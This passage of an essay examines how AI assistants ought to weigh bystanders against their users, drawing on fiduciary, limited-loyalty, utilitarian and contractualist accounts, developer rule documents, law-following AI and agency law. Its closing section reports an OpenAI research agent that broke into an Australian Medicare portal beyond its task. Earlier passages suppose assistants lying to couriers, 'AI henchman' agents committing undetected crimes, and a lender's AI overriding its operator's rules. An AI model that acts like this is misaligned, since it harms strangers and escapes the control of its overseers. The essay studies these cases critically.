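Fiduciary views address this conflict. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers can owe their users the four traditional duties of a fiduciary: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The argument concerns assistants that people rely on for weeks or months, for example for advice or companionship.

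Lange's argument starts from the developer's power over users. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it steps in. Users can't inspect the training or check that the assistant is working for them, and they come to depend on it more as they tell it more about themselves. This power alone doesn't create a fiduciary duty, because an employer also has a lot of power over an employee without being her fiduciary. Lange thinks the duty arises because the developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest. The developer makes this undertaking by designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned, which invites people to rely on it. He thinks this counts even if the terms of service deny it.

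A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A developer that trains an assistant to keep people talking for as long as possible has a conflict of loyalty, even if every user enjoys the conversations.

This argument gives strangers very little protection. None of the 200 people waiting for parcels relied on the user's assistant, and its developer never offered to act for them. Dun & Bradstreet had considerable power over CK, but it had not undertaken to look after her either. Lange discusses only what developers owe users and takes no position on whether fiduciary duties apply to other relationships.

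Stronger duties to users might make things worse for strangers, since a developer that fears complaints about disloyalty has a reason to make its assistants push harder for their users. But a fiduciary duty does not have to mean unlimited loyalty. A trustee, for example, may not steal to enrich a beneficiary.

### Limited loyalty

On the limited loyalty account, an AI serves its principals but may not wrong anyone else, even if the law would allow it. Wronging people is different from making them worse off. A bakery that attracts a rival's customers with better bread makes the rival worse off, but it would wrong the rival if it falsely told people the rival had mice.

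Limited loyalty permits the assistant to ask the courier first, because the other 200 people could have asked but were slower. But suppose somebody else has already asked, and the assistant gets the early delivery by falsely claiming that the parcel contains insulin. The 200 strangers still lose €1 each, or a little more in one case, but now the assistant has deceived the courier and cheated the person who asked first. Limited loyalty forbids this even if the lie is legal.

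The best argument for this account is that people can't make a wrong act right by delegating it. If it would be wrong for the user to lie to the courier, it would also be wrong for him to have an employee or a program do it. The argument does not require an AI to care about everyone equally. It should also appeal to people who disagree about much else, because nearly everyone thinks that threatening strangers or lying to them for money is usually wrong.

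The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a wrong. The booking agent that reserves three flights to be safe tells no lies, but it may leave other people stranded. Some would call this taking more than a fair share, and others sensible planning. The developer has to choose, so its moral views end up governing its users after all. It could prohibit only a few clear wrongs, but that would miss many of the cases that make people want more than loyalty from an AI.

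Limited loyalty also fails to account for the size of the harm. If the early delivery delayed 200,000 parcels instead of 200, the assistant would still only have asked first. One could add a rule against causing losses far out of proportion to the user's gain, but the assistant would have to weigh interests to apply it.

### Impartial weighing

On the impartial account, an AI should do whatever is best overall, and an interest counts the same whether it belongs to a user or a stranger. For the early delivery, the sum is

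30 − (200 × 1) = −170

The delivery leaves people €170 worse off in total, so the assistant should not ask for it. A careful version of the account would compare how much the losses matter to people, since €1 means more to a poor person. The example assumes everyone is in much the same position.

This is utilitarianism applied to an AI's choices. The best argument for it is that a loss is just as large when the person who suffers it has no assistant. An AI may know more about someone because he is its user, but it is hard to see why that should make his fish more important than other people's time.

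The main objection is that nobody could rely on such an assistant. A user might ask it to book a holiday and find that it had given the money to a hospital. It might reveal something the user had told it in confidence because other people would benefit more. It would also need to know a lot about strangers, such as what is in their parcels and how urgently they need it. Many of them would rather wait ten minutes than have someone else's AI find out.

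An AI that overrides people whenever its own calculations favour doing so would also be dangerous if those calculations were wrong. OpenAI rejects this role for its models in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company itself aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to "pursue" that goal "autonomously".

A utilitarian can answer much of this by weighing interests impartially when designing assistants instead of in each decision. Defence lawyers favour their clients, and society may be better off because they do. Similarly, if people generally benefit from having assistants they can trust, a utilitarian would build loyal ones, except in situations where loyalty reliably does more harm than good. In practice, this brings utilitarianism much closer to limited loyalty, though a utilitarian would choose the exceptions by their effects on people and not by whether anyone was wronged.

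### Justifiability

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object to two common descriptions of what an aligned AI should do: follow human intentions, and be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with several parties. Telling an assistant to be helpful, for example, does not settle whether it should help the man with the fish or the people behind him in the queue.

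Gabriel and Keeling also think both descriptions rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI's operation to the people it influences. Those people disagree about what is valuable, so it isn't enough for a developer to pick principles it considers correct. Gabriel and Keeling want AI systems to follow principles that come out of a fair process.

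In Lange's summary of their model, alignment involves four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Alignment can fail between any two of them, for instance when an AI advances its developer's interests at its user's expense. An assistant that obeys its user perfectly could therefore still be misaligned because of how it treats everyone else.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly looks for principles that set out what each party may claim, and expects the best ones to come from fair public deliberation. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues for including the people affected because they have a right to be heard about a technology that affects them profoundly, and because they may raise considerations others have missed.

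The best argument for justifiability is that it gives strangers a say without treating them as users. Most people accept that others put their own friends first, and they might accept an assistant that puts its user first if they could accept the same rule when they are the ones waiting. How much justification people can demand may depend on what is at stake. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argued that when AI becomes part of the institutions that shape people's lives, it must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. This standard fits a credit score like CK's better than a courier's route.

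Nobody can deduce from the idea of a fair process what that process would decide about the fish. But in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes testing a principle by comparing individual people's objections. If the assistant may not ask for the early delivery, its user loses €30. If it may, no stranger loses more than €1. The user's objection is stronger than any single stranger's, so the test permits the request.

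Scanlon argues that small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped and getting painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many viewers there are.

Now suppose that 199 of the strangers don't mind the delay, but one is waiting for €200 worth of flowers that will wilt. The net loss is still €170 (30 − 200 = −170). But the woman with the flowers has a stronger objection than the man with the fish, so the early delivery is no longer permissible under the comparison.

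| Account | 200 strangers lose €1 each | One stranger loses €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Permitted | Permitted |
| Limited loyalty | Permitted, unless the assistant lies or cheats | Permitted, unless the assistant lies or cheats |
| Impartial weighing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Justifiability, comparing one person at a time | Permitted | Forbidden |

Many people will feel that the flowers make a difference, and only justifiability explains why. But it would also permit the assistant to delay a million parcels for €30 worth of fish, as long as nobody lost more than €1, and at some point the number of people affected surely matters. The same objection applies to the Court of Appeal's reasoning about the face scans in Cardiff.

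*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* takes another approach, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When only one person can have something, a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim can do this. If the man with the fish and the woman with the flowers drew lots weighted by what each stood to lose, he would win 30 times in 230, or about 13% of the time. Unlike a direct comparison of their losses, this gives him some chance, but it also means that €200 worth of flowers will sometimes wilt to save €30 worth of fish.

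A harder problem is that people may reasonably disagree about which of these methods is fair. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving an AI its values: asking large numbers of people, training it on human ratings, and writing it a set of principles. They concluded that none of these gives an AI's morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. A fair process is supposed to supply that legitimacy, but no existing process could include everyone an assistant might affect.

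### When everyone has an assistant

The comparison of the fish with 200 short delays covers a single delivery. Gabriel and Keeling are concerned with principles, which would apply every time an assistant is in this situation.

Suppose all 201 people have the same assistant, and over 201 days each of them uses it once to save something worth €30. Each person gains €30 on one day and loses €1 on each of the other 200, ending up €170 worse off than if no assistant had asked for an early delivery. Everyone on the route now has a good reason to reject the principle that seemed acceptable for one parcel.

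No user can avoid this alone. If one user tells his assistant to hold back, he gives up his €30 and still loses €200 because of everyone else's assistants. All the users can therefore end up worse off even though each assistant does exactly what its own user wants.

The result is different when few people have assistants. If only 20 of the 201 do, each of them gains €30 and loses €19, for a net gain of €11. The other 181 lose €20 each and gain nothing. The users would have no reason to complain about their assistants, and the non-users, who would, are not customers of the company that made them. Comparing one person at a time also favours the non-users here, because their €20 loss is larger than the €11 a user would give up under a general rule.

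Someone who favours loyalty can reply that the courier should solve this, for example by charging for early delivery or limiting each household to one request a year. That is probably simpler than teaching every AI to consider the other people on a van's route. But the courier has to notice the problem and have a reason to fix it, and it may not care much about ten minutes of other people's time.

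### What developers' published rules provide

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the published rules OpenAI trains its models to follow, is closest to limited loyalty. It describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer (a business that builds on OpenAI's models) and then from the user. Within the root rules, OpenAI delegates "all remaining power" to these parties.

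Strangers have no place in this order. Text that a model finds on a web page or in a quoted message has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. If one of the people waiting for a parcel wrote to the assistant and asked it to stop jumping the queue, the assistant could consider the request as information but would not have to obey it. OpenAI has a good reason for this, because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by hiding commands in a website. But strangers then depend on the root rules and the user's goodwill.

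The root rules mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm to people or breaking the law. One of OpenAI's three stated goals is to prevent "serious harm to users or others", so strangers count when the potential harm is serious. The document also mentions harm to people's reputations, such as when a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about someone. This happened to Holmen, and OpenAI classes it as an error in carrying out a task.

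A delay worth €1 is hardly serious harm, and €200 worth of flowers probably isn't either, so these general rules would apparently let an assistant ask for the early delivery in both versions of the case. OpenAI also limits root rules to those it considers necessary for the broad range of "developers and users who will interact with this technology", and someone who only waits longer for a parcel doesn't interact with it.

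OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It last announced changes to the Spec in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), these mainly revised the rules on teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

Microsoft released a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation on 14 September 2026. The code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of very advanced AI and should guide Microsoft's models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at one rather than work around the rules.

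That could help strangers when there is a rule the model might otherwise work around. If the courier allows each household one early delivery a year, a model that follows the draft should not invent a second household to get another. But requiring human control does not determine which humans should have it. The man with the fish fully controls his assistant, and his control does not help the people behind him.

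The code also covers only the models that Microsoft builds, not the other companies' models that it hosts, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. Two businesses could rent AI agents from Microsoft that follow different rules about strangers. A person who deals with one of these agents, or loses a seat to it, would have no easy way to tell which rules it follows.

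The consultation itself is a small step towards justifiability, since people who never use Microsoft's models can comment before the company settles the rules. They would have to know about it, though, and Microsoft decides what to do with their comments.

### A question for institutions

LaCroix doubts that a developer could solve the problem by choosing the right account and training a model to follow it. He asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and thinks institutions have to answer this because alignment isn't a property of a model by itself. He divides people into shareholders, who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The man with the fish is a shareholder because he uses the assistant, and so is the company that made it.

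One of his reasons is that models, like the patrol software, optimize a measurable substitute for what people want. A good substitute becomes harder to find as developers try to include more people's interests. Training a model on average preferences also hides differences between people. In both versions of the parcel case, the 200 strangers lose an average of €1, so a model that used only the average could not distinguish a slight delay for everybody from the loss of one woman's flowers.

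LaCroix also argues that nobody can properly measure how well a complex system is aligned. That would take an exact statement of the true goal, and anyone who had one could have given it to the model in the first place. He concludes that societies should expect some misalignment and keep correcting it. They would need auditors and regulators, ways to represent the people affected, and procedures for contesting a system's goals as well as its individual results.

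He sees fair processes like those Gabriel and Keeling propose as useful but insufficient. Even if everyone agreed on how to choose an assistant's principles, the model might follow a poor substitute for them, and outsiders might be unable to check. People with more money and expertise would also have more influence over the process.

LaCroix's account of who should decide is convincing, but an institution also needs a standard for deciding. A regulator that heard all 201 people on the route would still have to choose between adding up their losses and comparing them one at a time, and LaCroix's argument doesn't settle which is right. Meanwhile, the assistant has to act each morning. Some of its behavior is also fairly easy to test. For example, anyone with access to the model can check whether it will tell a courier that a box of fish is insulin.

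His point is strongest when nobody lies. If the courier limits early deliveries, the people on the route know whose rule it is and can ask the courier to change it. But if the developer trains the same limit into its assistant, or decides not to, most of them will never learn that anyone made a choice.

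## Whether European law shows how to align AI with bystanders

A developer deciding how its assistant should treat strangers does not have to start from nothing. European legislatures and courts have argued for decades about what companies owe people they have never dealt with. If they had good reasons for their answers, some of those reasons may apply to an AI too:

1. European law gives people claims against those who run automated systems, even without any earlier relationship.
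2. People have these claims because a system affects them, whether or not they asked or paid for anything.
3. The reasons for these claims apply to how an AI behaves, and not only to the company behind it.

If all of this is true, an AI should not treat its operator's instructions as settling what it may do to bystanders.

That conclusion could mean only that an AI should refuse to break the law at a bystander's expense. This is consistent with all four accounts of whose interests an AI should serve, even loyalty. But the conclusion could also mean that an AI should sometimes hold back when an instruction is legal. The second reading would help many more bystanders, but it is much harder to derive from the law.

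### Being affected and being in the data

European law gives people rights against those who use their data, even if they are not customers. František Ryneš owed duties to a man his home security camera had filmed on the street, and the credit-scoring company SCHUFA owed duties to OQ, a loan applicant who had never hired it. These rights are often poorly enforced, and regulators have struggled to collect fines from the facial recognition company Clearview. But they still show what lawmakers thought a company owed to strangers.

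The GDPR protects people whether or not they asked or paid for anything, but only if somebody processes data about them. A shop that keeps a forgotten list of people who entered a competition in 2019 owes duties to everyone on it, even if the list no longer affects them, but an airline passenger who lost the last seat to an AI agent has no claim under the GDPR.

The argument that European law shows how to align AI with bystanders has a serious problem. If the law protects people because of their data, it offers little guidance on an AI that harms someone without handling their data.

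One reply is that the GDPR applies only when personal data are processed, but much of how it applies then depends on the effects on people. UF and AB won against SCHUFA because an old debt on file could keep them from taking part in economic life. Article 22 depends on whether a decision affects someone significantly. Some other laws apply even without data about the person. For example, the Bulgarian shopkeeper's discrimination claim did not depend on what the electricity company knew about her.

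European law therefore gives weight to effects on strangers, but usually only if a company also handles data about them. This makes it a better guide to the cases of CK or Holmen than to that of the stranded passenger.

Lawmakers had good reason to limit who can sue, because almost everything a business does affects somebody, and no court could hear all those people. A developer that trains an AI to be considerate gives nobody a right to sue, so it has less need for such a limit. The passenger's lack of a legal claim is therefore weak evidence that an AI may ignore her. But the case that an AI should consider her still needs a moral argument that doesn't rely on the GDPR.

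### From the company to its software

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, so the duty to give CK an explanation fell on Dun & Bradstreet, not on its scoring formula. One could conclude that European law shows how to regulate companies and has no bearing on how to train an AI.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should give AI agents duties of their own. They focus mainly on future agents that can do anything a human expert could do at a computer, and they compare two ways of building one. A "law-following AI" serves its principal but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman" avoids crimes that might get its principal into trouble but commits those it expects to get away with.

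Their argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent has to obey her principal's instructions only if they are lawful, and she is liable for breaking the law even if her principal told her to. A dishonest employer therefore has to find people willing to take that risk. If it can replace them with AI henchmen, everyone else loses a protection that the law has always relied on.

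O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. The law already does the reverse for small children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe's group answers the objection that an AI is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. They accept that people should blame the attacker for a stabbing, not the knife. But they argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

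Another objection is that many laws depend on what someone intended, and people disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may largely be a disposition to pursue some end, which an AI could have without any feelings. Courts already infer human defendants' intentions from their conduct, since they can't look into their minds.

The argument from European law may not need this new legal category. A company can meet some of its own duties, such as obeying the EU's ban on fake nudes, only by changing what its AI does. The reasons for protecting the woman in the photograph therefore apply to the AI's behaviour. But they don't show that the AI has to use its own judgement, because a separate filter might protect her just as well.

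### What a law-following AI would do for strangers

Making AI follow the law partly answers the complaint that a developer should not impose its morals on millions of users. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused AI companies of building in their employees' politics. They think the law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy in a democracy than any other single source of values. People also largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

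A law-following AI would spare bystanders some serious harm, since it would not hack a stranger's account or help its principal defraud her. But O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an AI should have to follow. They give priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence. They think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that do government work. Much of the protection the GDPR gives bystanders, such as the right to be told where a company got their data, could fall outside these priorities.

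An AI that had to follow the GDPR might sometimes have to consider bystanders in order to obey it. The law's test for legitimate interests already requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses, including strangers. The company could do this weighing in advance and give its AI a simple rule. But an agent that meets a situation nobody planned for would have to stop and ask, or do some of the weighing itself.

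An AI would also need a way to handle unclear law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could predict how a court would decide, ignoring any chance to bribe the judge or hide evidence. This doesn't work well for questions that rarely reach a court, which include most of the balancing that companies do under the GDPR. It could also give judges too much power. If one judge's ruling changed how every AI agent behaved, a mistake would spread immediately, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

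More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the idea "plausibly desirable" but do not try to state a consensus.

An AI that obeyed the law perfectly could still harm bystanders, because legislators wrote most laws to govern what people do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some things are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. The courier's early deliveries are an example, and a law-following AI would keep asking for them until legislators changed the law.

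### What agency law says about third parties

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares how lawyers and computer scientists think about agents. Computer scientists usually model two parties, the agent and the principal who gives it a goal. Agency law adds a third, because an agent normally deals with someone else on the principal's behalf.

The law protects that third party in several ways. If an agent buys goods without disclosing that she acts for someone else, the seller can demand payment from her. If she claims more authority than she has and the seller loses money as a result, the seller can sue her. Riedl and Desai argue that without such rules a principal could keep the benefits of using an agent and reject the liabilities, and soon nobody would want to deal with agents.

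One proposal is for developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they represent. For example, some software books restaurant tables and resells the reservations. Diners pay more, and the restaurant is left with an empty table if nobody buys. If every agent had to say whom it was booking for, the restaurant could accept a booking from a regular customer's assistant and refuse one from a reseller.

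However, the restaurant is a party to the booking and can refuse it. The third parties in this work are mostly sellers, not people outside the transaction. The reasoning could extend to bystanders, since they too can bear the harm from what an agent does for its principal. They may need protection more than a seller does, because they can't decline to deal with the agent. But this extension goes beyond what Riedl and Desai argue.

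Another of Riedl and Desai's examples counts against it. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a record player for less than $500, and two sellers offer the same model. The agent buys from the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end cruelty to animals. Riedl and Desai consider this disloyal, because the agent has put its developer's values ahead of its user's money. They conclude that an agent should be loyal "except when the actions violate the law".

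Agency law therefore supports an AI that refuses to break the law, but gives little support to one that sacrifices its user's interests to help strangers. For example, a human travel agent who gets her client the last seat on a plane has done her job well.

### European law outside Europe

European law could also be wrong, since a vote in the European Parliament doesn't make a rule morally right. Legislators make mistakes and bargain with lobbyists, and courts disagree with one another. The court in Cologne allowed Meta's training, but another court might have stopped it.

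The argument can treat the law as a collection of reasons that lawyers have tested on real disputes, rather than as proof. One of these reasons is that a person can't protect herself from a system she doesn't know about, so whoever runs it should not wait for her to complain. That can convince someone in Texas who doesn't care about the GDPR. Some of the same conclusions also appear in other legal traditions, which strengthens the argument. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and the agency law that O'Keefe and colleagues rely on is also American.

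But if law is a good source of values because it is democratic, that is a reason not to apply European law outside Europe. Voters in Texas can't replace the lawmakers who made the GDPR, as voters in Europe can. A developer that trained its models to apply European rules everywhere would again be choosing values for people who never agreed to them, so it would have to defend those rules on their merits.

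### An AI that questions its operator

Suppose a lender's AI approves an applicant the lender's rules would reject, because it thinks the rules are unfair to her. Even if she deserves the loan, nobody gave the AI the authority to make that decision, and the lender can't easily find out how often it does this. The AI may also refuse someone the rules would have accepted. It can't pay compensation or lose its job, so it would have power over both the lender and the applicants without answering to either.

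This is a good objection to an AI that acts on its own view of what people deserve, but a weaker one to an AI that stops and asks. If the AI tells the lender that a rule seems to treat the applicant unfairly and leaves the decision to an employee, the lender remains in charge and can't later say it didn't know. But the applicant then depends on the employee, who may tell the AI to carry on.

An AI that refuses to take part in something illegal is somewhere in between, because it limits what its operator can do, but the operator can look up the law and argue about it. O'Keefe and colleagues still worry that an AI might reach very unusual legal conclusions and act on them, which is one reason they want it to predict how a court would rule.

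The AI may also not know whom it affects, and it might have to pry into strangers' lives to find out. But it can often consider people without knowing who they are. After a cancelled flight, it can assume that other passengers need seats too, which is enough reason not to hold three seats overnight. Sometimes it has better information, because the other person's name is on the screen.

### What the public can find out about AI agents

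An operator can be in charge of an AI agent and still leave bystanders with nobody to complain to. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see what an outsider could learn from them. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What a reader could look for | Clear | Partly visible | Unclear, missing or not applicable |
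|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| A record of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A pause before an important step | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| A way to repair harm | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Effects on third parties were clear in 30 documents, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get a review or remedy. That document was about how to design AI systems that people can contest, and it did not describe a particular agent.

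These figures don't show how many agents have such safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in enough detail to study, so the sample isn't representative, and one person did most of the coding. They also recorded only public information. An airline may have a good complaints desk that no research paper mentions, and someone writing about a new way to train agents has little reason to discuss complaints. The other documents showed a similar pattern, but there were only 17 of them.

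The results fit what Riedl and Desai say about computer science. Many writers on AI agents notice that an agent can affect outsiders but seldom explain what those outsiders can do about it. Shi and DiFranzo also warn against treating a detailed record as a solution. A developer can use the record to find a bug, but it doesn't help someone who will never see it.

### A cancelled booking

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, record, checkpoint, validation, repair and challenge. Among other cases, they mention an agent that cancels another passenger's booking. An invented version of this case shows where a loyal assistant would behave differently from a considerate one, which also has some regard for bystanders.

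A conference organiser books two speakers who have never met onto the same flight, under one reservation code. One of them decides not to go and tells his AI assistant to cancel as cheaply as possible. The airline's website cancels the whole reservation for free but charges €25 to cancel for only one passenger. In this hypothetical case, the airline's terms let either passenger cancel for both, doing so is legal, and the man has told his assistant he doesn't care about the other speaker.

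Most people would care, so a loyal assistant that understood its user would pay the €25. The two assistants act differently only because this user doesn't care.

The question of permission arises because the code opens both bookings. A loyal assistant could reason that its user may do whatever the airline's terms allow, while a considerate one would distinguish what the code lets him do from what he has the right to decide. Shi and DiFranzo likewise write that access to a customer's account does not imply authority over every traveller.

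The loyal assistant cancels both tickets, which saves its user €25. The considerate assistant offers to cancel only his own ticket. If he won't pay the fee, it cancels nothing and tells him why. He can still cancel both tickets himself on the website, so the assistant leaves the decision to him and only declines to carry it out.

The loyal assistant records for its user that it cancelled the reservation without a fee. The considerate one also records what happened to the other passenger's ticket and who gave the instructions, with a reference number she could quote. She should be able to see the part about her ticket, but not the man's messages about why he is staying at home.

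The checkpoint has to come before the airline cancels anything. A loyal assistant might ask its user, "Cancel this reservation?" A considerate one would show him both names and point out that the woman will lose her seat. Because he can't give approval for her, it would also have to ask her or the organiser before cancelling her ticket.

For validation, the loyal assistant checks that the airline hasn't charged its user. The considerate assistant also checks that the woman's ticket is still valid. It uses the airline's records because its own summary could repeat its mistake.

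Suppose the website mistakenly cancels both tickets anyway. The loyal assistant has nothing to fix, because its user has what he wanted. The considerate one tells him and the airline at once, while the woman's seat may still be free. If the airline has already sold it, somebody has to buy her another ticket. The assistant can't decide who should pay, so its operator needs a rule in advance.

If the loyal assistant cancelled the woman's ticket, she may find out only at the airport, where the airline can tell her that somebody with the code did it. The GDPR might give her rights against the assistant's operator, since the assistant handled her name, but she doesn't know that an assistant was involved. The considerate assistant makes sure she gets a message in time, with the reference number and a contact at the operator. It should not judge her complaint itself, because she needs a person who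 can overrule it and put things right.

Much of this depends on people other than the developer. The operator has to provide the contact, and the airline has to accept a correction. The airline could also solve most of the problem by letting passengers cancel separately for free.

The case is also easier than the one about the last seat. The woman already had a ticket, and the assistant could see her name. The stranded passenger had no ticket for that flight and no connection to the booking that took the seat. The other traveler's agent had permission to buy it, and there was no mistake for anyone to fix. Even a considerate agent might have bought the seat, though it would not have held two more seats in reserve.

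### A late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents from the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, the agent found a way into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

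Nobody had told the agent to break in. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, and it seems to have tried whatever might complete its research task. A law-following AI would have stopped when it couldn't get the data legally.

The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox, and ordered an urgent review (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

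A considerate agent that had broken in by mistake would have told OpenAI immediately, which could have saved almost eight weeks. But OpenAI then took another four weeks to send an email, and training the agent differently would not have shortened that delay.
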